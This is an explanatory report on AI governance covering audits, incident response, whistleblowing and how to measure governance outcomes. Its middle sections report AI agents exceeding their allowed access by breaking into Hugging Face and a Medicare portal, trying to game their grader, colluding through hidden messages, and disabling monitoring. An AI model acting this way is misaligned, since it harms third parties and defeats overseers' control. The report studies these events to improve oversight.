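*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, used the tobacco industry as a warning that companies can distort evidence even when they have to disclose it. A 2025 draft of SB 53 included a stronger check, requiring developers to have an outside audit of their compliance every year from 2030. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the date was chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The law as passed does not require these audits. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a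 critique by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

Officials can compare a developer's framework with its system cards, confidential summaries of internal risks and incident reports, and contradictions would justify questions. But the developer writes all of these documents, so if its staff skipped a promised test and didn't report it, the state would probably find out only from an employee or an independent auditor.

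In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on outside assessment of AI, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers similar proposals from other states, the federal government and industry. The two California laws should make it easier to find a credible auditor, but SB 53 still lets developers decide whether to use one.

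### The face-analysis companies named in 2018

The best evidence that an audit can change AI products comes from software that is long out of date. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of members of African and European parliaments, and found that the programs made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on anyone else. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018, in their study *Gender Shades*.

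Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered.

| Company | Named in 2018? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
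| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within 190 days of receiving their results, and IBM did so in 66. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Performance for other groups did not get worse, so the companies could have sold a better product earlier without trading accuracy for fairness.

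The comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't prove that public naming caused the improvement. Nobody had given those two companies the same test in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers did not choose at random which companies to name, and five companies is a very small sample. Kairos had also responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the study had affected it too. There is stronger evidence for an effect in the fact that IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions, and that the biggest gains came where *Gender Shades* had found the biggest problem. It would be surprising if the timing were a coincidence, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

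The companies could also have improved mainly on this kind of test. The researchers had not released their photographs, but their paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. In some respects, the choice of criteria therefore affected IBM's result more than the new version of its software did, which is a good reason not to let a company choose them.

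Fewer mistakes on a benchmark also don't show that fewer people were harmed. Confirming someone's identity is a different task from guessing their sex, and it matters more when police use the software. In 2019, after software had improved at guessing sex, NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and still found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

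### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City tried to make such audits routine with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. The law also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).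 Auditors may leave out some historical data if the summary discloses this.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by November 2024, which came to 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used hiring software, though the law would not cover all of it.

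The low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the city takes this to mean that the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can conclude that the score is not the most important factor. That conclusion is hard to defend if the recruiters read only the 40 highest-scoring applications out of 400, but an outsider can't see how they work. A website with no audit might belong to an employer that uses no such tool, one that considers itself exempt, or one that is breaking the law.

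This discretion also makes the published results misleading. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. In an invented example, 70 of 100 employers have fair tools and 30 have unfair ones. If 20% of the employers with fair tools publish their audits and 2% of the others do, about 96% of the published audits will look good, although 30% of the tools are unfair.

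Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible for the law and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and little effort to look for violations. Complaints were always likely to be a poor source of cases, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them can't complain about it. The department agreed to adopt most of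 the comptroller's recommendations.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law led some employers to avoid automated tools even before any enforcement. Applicants benefited only if the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer, and nobody seems to have measured that. Some vendors may also have corrected their products before an audit they expected to become public, but there is no before-and-after comparison like Raji and Buolamwini's to show whether they did.

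### Audits that change something

The evidence of change is much better for *Gender Shades* than for New York's law, even though only the law had legal force. The *Gender Shades* researchers chose which companies to test and what counted as an error, so a company with a bad product could not opt out. They published results that customers could use to compare competing products. An employer in New York can avoid such a comparison, and the people with most reason to care about a bad result are job applicants, who can't easily choose another employer.

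The companies in *Gender Shades* also had an unusually easy problem to solve, because they could retrain a product within months and gain a better one. A developer has much more reason to argue with auditors who find that it needs to delay a release or double its security staff. Public naming is less suitable for audits of a company's procedures, because a detailed report on weak security would help attackers. In that case the board has to apply the pressure that customers and newspapers applied in 2018, which it can do only if directors receive the full report and are willing to hold up a release until managers have dealt with the findings.

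Signs that an audit only certifies usually appear in its paperwork. The company chose the criteria, or removed an awkward system from the scope after seeing a draft. The auditor read policies but spoke to no one who follows them, and relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness. Managers closed findings by declaring them fixed, and the same findings returned the next year. A lack of serious findings is weaker evidence, since the company may be well run. It is more suspicious if an incident soon afterwards exposes a weakness the auditors should have seen, or if the company has just replaced a more critical auditor.

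Companies that hire auditors under the White House accord can avoid some of these problems in the contract. It could list the records and people the auditor may see, require the auditor to report any refusal to the board, set a date for the findings, and provide for a paid second visit to test the corrections. It should also say when the findings expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold, for example because the company has changed the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so auditors would have needed to repeat an audit of the first model's behaviour within about three months.

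## How organisations detect failures, respond to them and hear warnings from staff

Between audits, an organisation depends on its own alarms and staff to notice when an AI system goes wrong. OpenAI had both in the summer of 2026 but missed several chances to stop its agents before they broke into another company. It has since published a detailed account of those weeks.

### From the first alarm to a changed rule

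Suppose a bank lets an AI agent answer customers' questions and refund disputed card fees. To be able to reconstruct a mistake, the bank needs to log the customer's request, the agent's answer, every action the agent took in other systems, the version of the model, and any reasoning the agent wrote out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and adopters should keep for investigators, with particular attention to tools and written reasoning. In one of its examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable, and a log of only the agent's final answers might not have explained why.

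The bank then sets alarms. Suppose staff normally correct 8 of the agent's 400 refunds a day. An alarm set at 12 corrections would go off by chance on about 40 days a year, and staff would soon ignore it. One set at 16 would go off by chance about three times a year, and if the error rate tripled, it would still have a 97% chance of going off on the first day. Some events, such as the agent trying to open accounts unrelated to its task, are serious enough to need an alarm the first time they happen.

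Someone on duty must be able to switch the agent off without asking the executive who promised customers instant refunds. Switching it off may not contain the failure, because queued refunds may still go out and the agent's passwords may still work. Staff should copy the logs before restarting anything, since a restart can destroy evidence. The bank should then tell the affected customers what it knows, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

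The first explanation of a failure is often too narrow. If a bank's AI agent pays 300 refunds twice, the immediate cause might be a vendor's update, but the bank also needs to know why nobody retested the agent after the update and why the alarm took a week to go off. If the bank only installs the vendor's fix, the next update can cause the same problem. It could also require the agent to pass a set of saved test cases before any update goes live, and check three months later that staff are following the rule.

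ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage IT, polled European organisations in 2026. Most could not quickly stop a malfunctioning AI system or explain its failures, according to OECD's *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption*. That source is an AI-generated summary with no percentages or sample details, so it supports only the broad claim that both problems are common. Organisations can address slow shutdowns with switch-off drills, but those that buy their AI will find failures harder to explain unless their contracts give them access to the vendor's logs.

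### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack in a closed environment. It had switched off the safeguards that customers encounter to measure the models' full ability. The agents running on these models found ways to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and copied some private code. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

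A release review could not have caught the problem, because nobody was proposing to release the research model. Release reviews also rely on tests of dangerous abilities, which a developer has to run beforehand. The behaviour had begun even earlier, during training runs in May. A review before each training or test run would have been more useful. Before approving the run, the reviewer could ask whether the environment can contain this particular model, whether monitoring is on, and who will answer the alerts.

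OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents' work. They did not cover these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It could have monitored the tests without spoiling them, because a monitor that only watches doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do.

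Even without those monitors, OpenAI had several warnings, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and to agents' messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
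| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Staff took the system offline and repaired it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | Staff began stopping the tests and connected their agents to the break-in on 20 July |

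The decision on 27 June not to stop the hacking test is easy to understand, because people expect such a test to produce activity that looks like hacking, and stopping it would have meant losing results. But the responders had also found agents exchanging messages when they were supposed to work in isolation, and on-call staff seem to have had no rule that this alone was a reason to stop.

On 5 July responders treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents reached the internet by another route the day after testing resumed. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, and responders had linked those messages to the June alert, but the leaders of the July response did not know about them. Had they known, they would have had more reason to ask why the agents kept trying and whether any single fix would hold.

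Hugging Face's security staff and software detected and stopped the intrusion on their side, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems that was not part of the break-in. OpenAI was therefore alerted when its agents attacked its own systems, but had no alarm for their attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI that weekend, Hugging Face might have had to trace the break-in itself. Its investigation had already found signs pointing to OpenAI.

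### METR's investigation

At OpenAI's invitation, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at its offices studying how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received a task that was impossible to solve as intended, and looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

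Part of the cause was simply that the test included tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A reviewer can't always tell an impossible task from a very hard one, but somebody could have asked before the run what a very persistent model would do with a task it couldn't finish.

The investigation is much less informative about OpenAI's management. Its scope excluded the early warnings from training, the company's response and its planned remedies, so most of what the public knows about who missed which alert comes from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They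 also acknowledge that some of their drafting choices reflected a wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They stand by their findings, and their candour about these pressures is a reason to trust them. But a developer shouldn't be able to edit a report on its own accident, just as an airline can't edit an official investigator's report on a crash.

METR has since called for fuller investigations. The Decoder reports that these would establish which safeguards were active, whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, so investigators could first do a shorter one and publish the basic facts. A full investigation should also include interviews with the people who were on call, because the agents' messages can't show why staff let a test continue.

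### What OpenAI changed

The most important change is that the 30-minute rule for serious alerts now requires those who want to continue a test to justify doing so. On 27 June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would probably have stopped then, two weeks before the break-in, if the monitors had rated the alert as severe.

OpenAI also now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarts addresses the hasty return to testing on 7 July. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

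OpenAI took several days to stop the research model. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another version still in light use on 29 July. Adopters that lose track of their AI tools have the same problem. Like them, developers need an inventory of their models, including unreleased ones.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, stopped all use of the research model and of models derived from it, and moved staff to security and safety work. It has allowed some research to resume under the new controls, but other projects need further upgrades first. It has not published the total cost of these measures.

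It is too early to tell whether the changes work. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure suggests that OpenAI's staff are looking harder for such problems, but a 30-minute rule doesn't help if nobody receives the alert. Agents should not be able to tamper with the alarm system, and staff should regularly plant a harmless fake violation to check that the alert reaches someone.

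### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The state calls this a public nuisance, a broad legal term for conduct that endangers the community. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53.

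California mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI's own timeline partly supports this. The company has written that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". But a sign that one team noticed in May does not prove that executives knew of the danger, and the state will probably need internal messages to show who knew what. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

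OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence, because a hazard known across the industry is easier to foresee. It is a better argument about remedies, because an order against one company would leave its competitors free to keep testing as before. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### Late notice to Australia

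After the break-in, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. Among other things, it found that an agent had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that breach from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

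On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

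The first 54 days of the delay were a failure of detection. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and found out only because it had kept the logs and went back to read them. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, and they are the part to compare with the deadlines that developers face:

| Rule | Deadline | Date, counting from 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 13 August |
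| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's actual notice to Services Australia | None | 10 September |

OpenAI may not have broken any of these rules. SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly, and the Code's deadlines are for reports to European regulators. Neither sets a deadline for telling the victim, so a developer could report an incident to Californian or European authorities on time without telling the organisation whose systems its agent had entered.

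OpenAI had some reason to take its time, because its staff were reviewing an enormous number of runs and a mistaken accusation against its own agent would have wasted Australian officials' time. But it didn't need to finish investigating before warning them, and anyone else could have used the portal's weakness during those 29 days. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra during that time, on 3 September, so the public judged the release without knowing about the Medicare breach.

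The notice was then delayed in Australia. OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public and described it as a "security vulnerability". Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for another week. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. OpenAI could have telephoned the agency's head of security and said plainly that its own agent had broken in. An organisation that might receive such a call needs a contact who can reach someone at any hour.

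In another incident, OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages. According to Gizmodo, two anonymous people told Reuters that the company had known for weeks before the news broke. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether the report was on time.

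On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with its first six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new way for staff to report safety issues internally. The framework is an improvement on disclosing incidents after a journalist asks about them. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the law should cover such incidents at every company.

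### Warnings from staff

The team that saw agents exchanging messages in May had information that could have prevented the break-in, but the warning didn't reach people who would have understood its importance. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone silenced the team. Clear escalation rules are the remedy for this kind of failure. Whistleblowing channels are for cases where the person who should act on a warning would prefer not to hear it.

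A good whistleblowing policy covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It also covers serious risks that break no law, because much of what could go wrong with AI is legal and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Staff need someone to tell outside their own chain of command, such as an independent director, and should be free to go to a regulator without asking first. The company should promise a reply by a fixed date, forbid retaliation, and keep executives out of any investigation into their own conduct.

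Anonymity helps protect staff who report problems, but it protects them less when few people know about the problem. If only six people know that a test went wrong, an anonymous message about it probably came from one of them. An outside ombudsman can reduce this risk by speaking to several members of the team before raising the matter, so that the company can't easily tell who came forward.

Non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise a company, can defeat even a well-written policy. Former employees are often a company's best-informed critics, and they no longer have a job there to lose. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements of this kind or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to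 sign, expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, but a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and told those who had signed that they could still raise safety concerns. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, had published an open letter asking developers to give up such agreements. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and an independent expert body, and for protection for people who go public after other routes have failed. Companies can fairly object to the last request, because a worried employee could reveal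 details that help thieves or attackers. Giving staff a route to a regulator that can receive secrets safely would meet much of that objection.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic appears to have published its own later that year. SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel but not a published policy. Publication would let job applicants compare companies and former employees point out where practice differs from the policy.

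The clearest case of a staff warning that changed a decision is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, where test results and OpenAI's commercial interests both supported the staff. Warnings without such support have been less effective, as the GPT-4o testers found. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that the company reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security and later cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI has denied dismissing him for raising concerns. Companies rarely publicise the warnings they heed, so these cases can't show how often warnings succeed.

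Directors can judge a reporting channel partly by how staff use it. If a company with thousands of employees receives no reports in a year, its staff probably don't know about the channel or don't trust it. Directors can also ask how long staff who reported concerns waited for an answer, and how many of them still worked at the company a year later.

Organisations that use AI need much the same arrangements on a smaller scale. A nurse who notices that the sepsis software keeps missing patients should be able to report it to someone other than the manager who chose the software. The reporting form should take two minutes to complete and accept near misses, where somebody caught the error in time. The hospital should also tell the nurse what happened next, because people stop reporting when they never hear back.

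### When more reports mean better detection

Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The significance of that number depends on how the incidents were discovered. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by rereading old logs. A developer that kept no logs, or never looked at them, would have had one fewer known incident.

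Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have described more of its incidents in enough detail to make the list, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often. METR also warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they didn't report or catch.

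Managers have a reason to look less carefully for incidents if the count damages their company's reputation or helps a prosecutor. California could reduce this risk by treating a company more leniently for incidents it found and promptly reported than for those it hid or learned of from the victim. It should not excuse the reported incidents entirely, because a careless company could then avoid the consequences just by reporting them.

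A rise in reports is more reassuring if the additional incidents are mostly minor, staff find them sooner, and the company's own monitoring detects them before outsiders report them. It is more worrying if the same failure recurs after the company has declared it fixed, or if serious cases increase along with minor ones. By these standards, OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. It found the Medicare breach itself but took nearly two months to do so, and Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

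## How to measure whether governance reduces harm

The number of incidents a company knows about depends partly on how hard it looks, so that number alone doesn't show whether its governance works. To find out, researchers have to choose which harm to measure, count it in a way that doesn't depend on the governance, and estimate how much of it would have happened without the governance. The last step is the hardest, and most published research on AI governance doesn't attempt it.

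### Process measures and outcome measures

A hospital might report that it tested 90% of its predictive models on its own patients, that its AI committee met eleven times, and that every nurse completed the training. These are process measures. An outcome measure would be the number of sepsis patients who got antibiotics late, or who died. The hospital could improve all three process measures without treating patients any sooner.

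Process measures are easy to collect and available immediately, and an organisation needs some of them. If deaths don't fall after a hospital introduces a new check, its managers need to know whether staff carried it out. But the figures become less reliable once managers have a reason to raise them, because a committee can, for example, report twice as many reviews by spending half as long on each.

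Some measures fall between the two, such as the share of serious alerts that somebody answers within 30 minutes. A hospital can track whether a nurse saw a sepsis alert, whether the patient got antibiotics earlier, and whether the patient survived. If nurses see more alerts but patients don't get antibiotics any sooner, the hospital can look for the problem between those two steps.

Outcome measures also need a denominator. In an invented example, a bank's AI agent makes 100 wrong refunds in 100,000 requests one year and 150 in 200,000 the next. More customers suffer from mistakes in the second year, but the error rate is a quarter lower.

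Most large datasets on AI governance contain only process measures. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied almost 3,000 companies, and only 31% could show that they had a dedicated team or resource for governing AI, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*. This figure shows how many companies have given somebody the job, but not whether their AI systems make fewer mistakes as a result.

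### What different studies can show

The table lists study designs from weakest to strongest, judged by how well they can show that governance caused a fall in harm.

| Design | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report survey | What organisations say they do, and what their staff think of it | People judge their own work, and enthusiasts are more likely to answer |
| Expert grades | How a company's visible practices compare with what experts recommend | Good documents can earn good grades even if harm doesn't fall |
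| Incident counts | What kinds of failure happen and become known | Better detection raises the count |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether harm changed when governance did | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Comparison with similar organisations | Whether harm fell more where governance changed | The organisations may differ in ways nobody measured |
| Experiment | Whether the governance caused the change | The result may not hold elsewhere, and disasters are too rare to count |

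The order would be different for other questions. For example, interviews are better than an experiment for learning why nurses ignore an alert.

Most of the research uses the weaker designs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in industry handle matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. Of these, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two included controlled experiments.

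Interview studies can show how organisations test for fairness, but they can't establish whether the products became fairer. In studies published before about 2022, fairness testing usually depended on a few committed individuals or followed a public scandal. Many practitioners interviewed since 2023 describe established procedures, and some companies have created specialist jobs. But research in finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

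The review probably makes the shortage of outcome research look somewhat worse than it is. Deng and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies with industry practitioners as participants and stopped searching in August 2025. Those rules would probably exclude Raji and Buolamwini's repeat test of face-analysis software and the Michigan tests of Epic's sepsis model, both of which measured errors directly.

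### Asking companies about their own governance

*Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier, 2024) describes a survey that Ohio State University sent to data governance officials at American companies in early 2023. Of the 75 who replied, nearly 40% said their company got "a lot" or "a great deal" of value from its programme for managing AI responsibly. Another 38% reported a moderate amount, and nobody said their company got no value. They ranked product quality as the area that gained most, ahead of legal risk.

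The result on product quality suggests that governance may do more than keep companies out of court. But the researchers didn't ask how governance improved quality, and they had no measurements of the products. Many of the respondents presumably worked on the programmes they were judging. Most came from large companies, few of the people contacted replied, and most of the programmes were at an early stage. Dennis Hirsch, one of the survey's leaders, expected a broader sample of businesses to be less positive.

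IBM's yearly study of data breaches has a larger sample and tries to measure losses. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the study, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. IBM has a commercial interest in the results, which favour the kinds of security products it sells. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

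ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) sets out the figures on AI policies:

| AI governance policy | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| In place | 37% | 32% |
| In development | 22% | 33% |
| None | 41% | 35% |

Fewer organisations had a finished policy in the 2026 study, but fewer had no policy at all, so the results could support a claim of either progress or decline. The study recruits different organisations each year, so the change may not reflect what happened at any particular company.

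IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that breaches cost about $147,000 less than average at organisations with AI governance policies, $192,000 less at those with AI governance technology, and $111,000 less at those with board-level oversight. The average breach that year cost $4.44 million, so having a policy was associated with a saving of about 3%.

The AI policies themselves may have saved nothing, because IBM looked at 30 factors one at a time, and an organisation with an AI policy probably also has better encryption and trains its staff more. Together, the 21 factors associated with lower costs would take almost $3.8 million off the cost of a $4.4 million breach, which is implausible. This suggests that many of the factors are signs of the same thing, a well-run security department. IBM acknowledges that factors it left out might explain the results. It also acknowledges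 that its sample was not scientific and that nobody can calculate margins of error from it, so there is no way to tell whether the $147,000 difference is more than chance.

The costs are also mainly the breached organisation's own, such as investigation, fines and lost business. Harm to a customer whose identity was stolen is counted only to the extent that the organisation paid to help or compensate them, or lost their business.

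A more basic problem is that every organisation in the study had a breach. If a policy prevents breaches, the organisations it protected are missing from the data, which can make the policy look harmful. In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 companies without a policy have a small breach costing $2 million, and 20 have a large one costing $10 million. A policy that prevented 60 of the small breaches and none of the large ones would cut total losses from $360 million to $240 million, but the average cost per breach would rise from $3.6 million to $6 million.

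| 1,000 companies | Small breaches | Large breaches | Total cost | Average per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a policy | 80 | 20 | $360 million | $3.6 million |
| With a policy | 20 | 20 | $240 million | $6 million |

A policy could cut total losses by a third, yet a study of only breached companies could find that breaches cost $2.4 million more at companies with the policy. To learn whether policies prevent breaches, researchers would also have to include companies that had no breaches. IBM's cost averages also exclude very large breaches, so researchers can learn little from them about disasters.

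### Grading companies from outside

Expert graders have less reason to be generous than a company's own staff do. For the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers across 37 indicators, and seven experts graded the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

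The experts graded six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and current harms. Not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. This lets specialists use their judgment, but two who agree on the facts could still give different grades because they disagree about what matters.

Most of the indicators concern process. The section on current harms comes closer to measuring outcomes because it covers reported incidents and models' scores on safety benchmarks, but the institute acknowledges that this section probably understates real harm. The graders relied mainly on public documents and on survey answers from five of the companies, and had to assume that official reports were true.

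OpenAI's result shows what such grades can miss. The institute put OpenAI ahead of the other developers on risk assessment, partly because OpenAI tested for a wide range of dangers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and within six weeks OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The graders could not have known about the early warnings inside the company. One incident doesn't show that the grade was wrong, since a company can assess risks better than its rivals and still have a serious accident.

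Researchers could check whether the grades predict harm by comparing each edition with the following year's incidents. With only nine companies, the rankings by grade and by incidents would need a correlation of about 0.7 for researchers to reasonably rule out chance. They would also have to adjust for how much people use each company's models, because a careful developer with a billion users may have more incidents than a careless one with a million.

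A stricter method is to grade companies on whether they kept specific promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the earliest companies, scored lowest at 13%.

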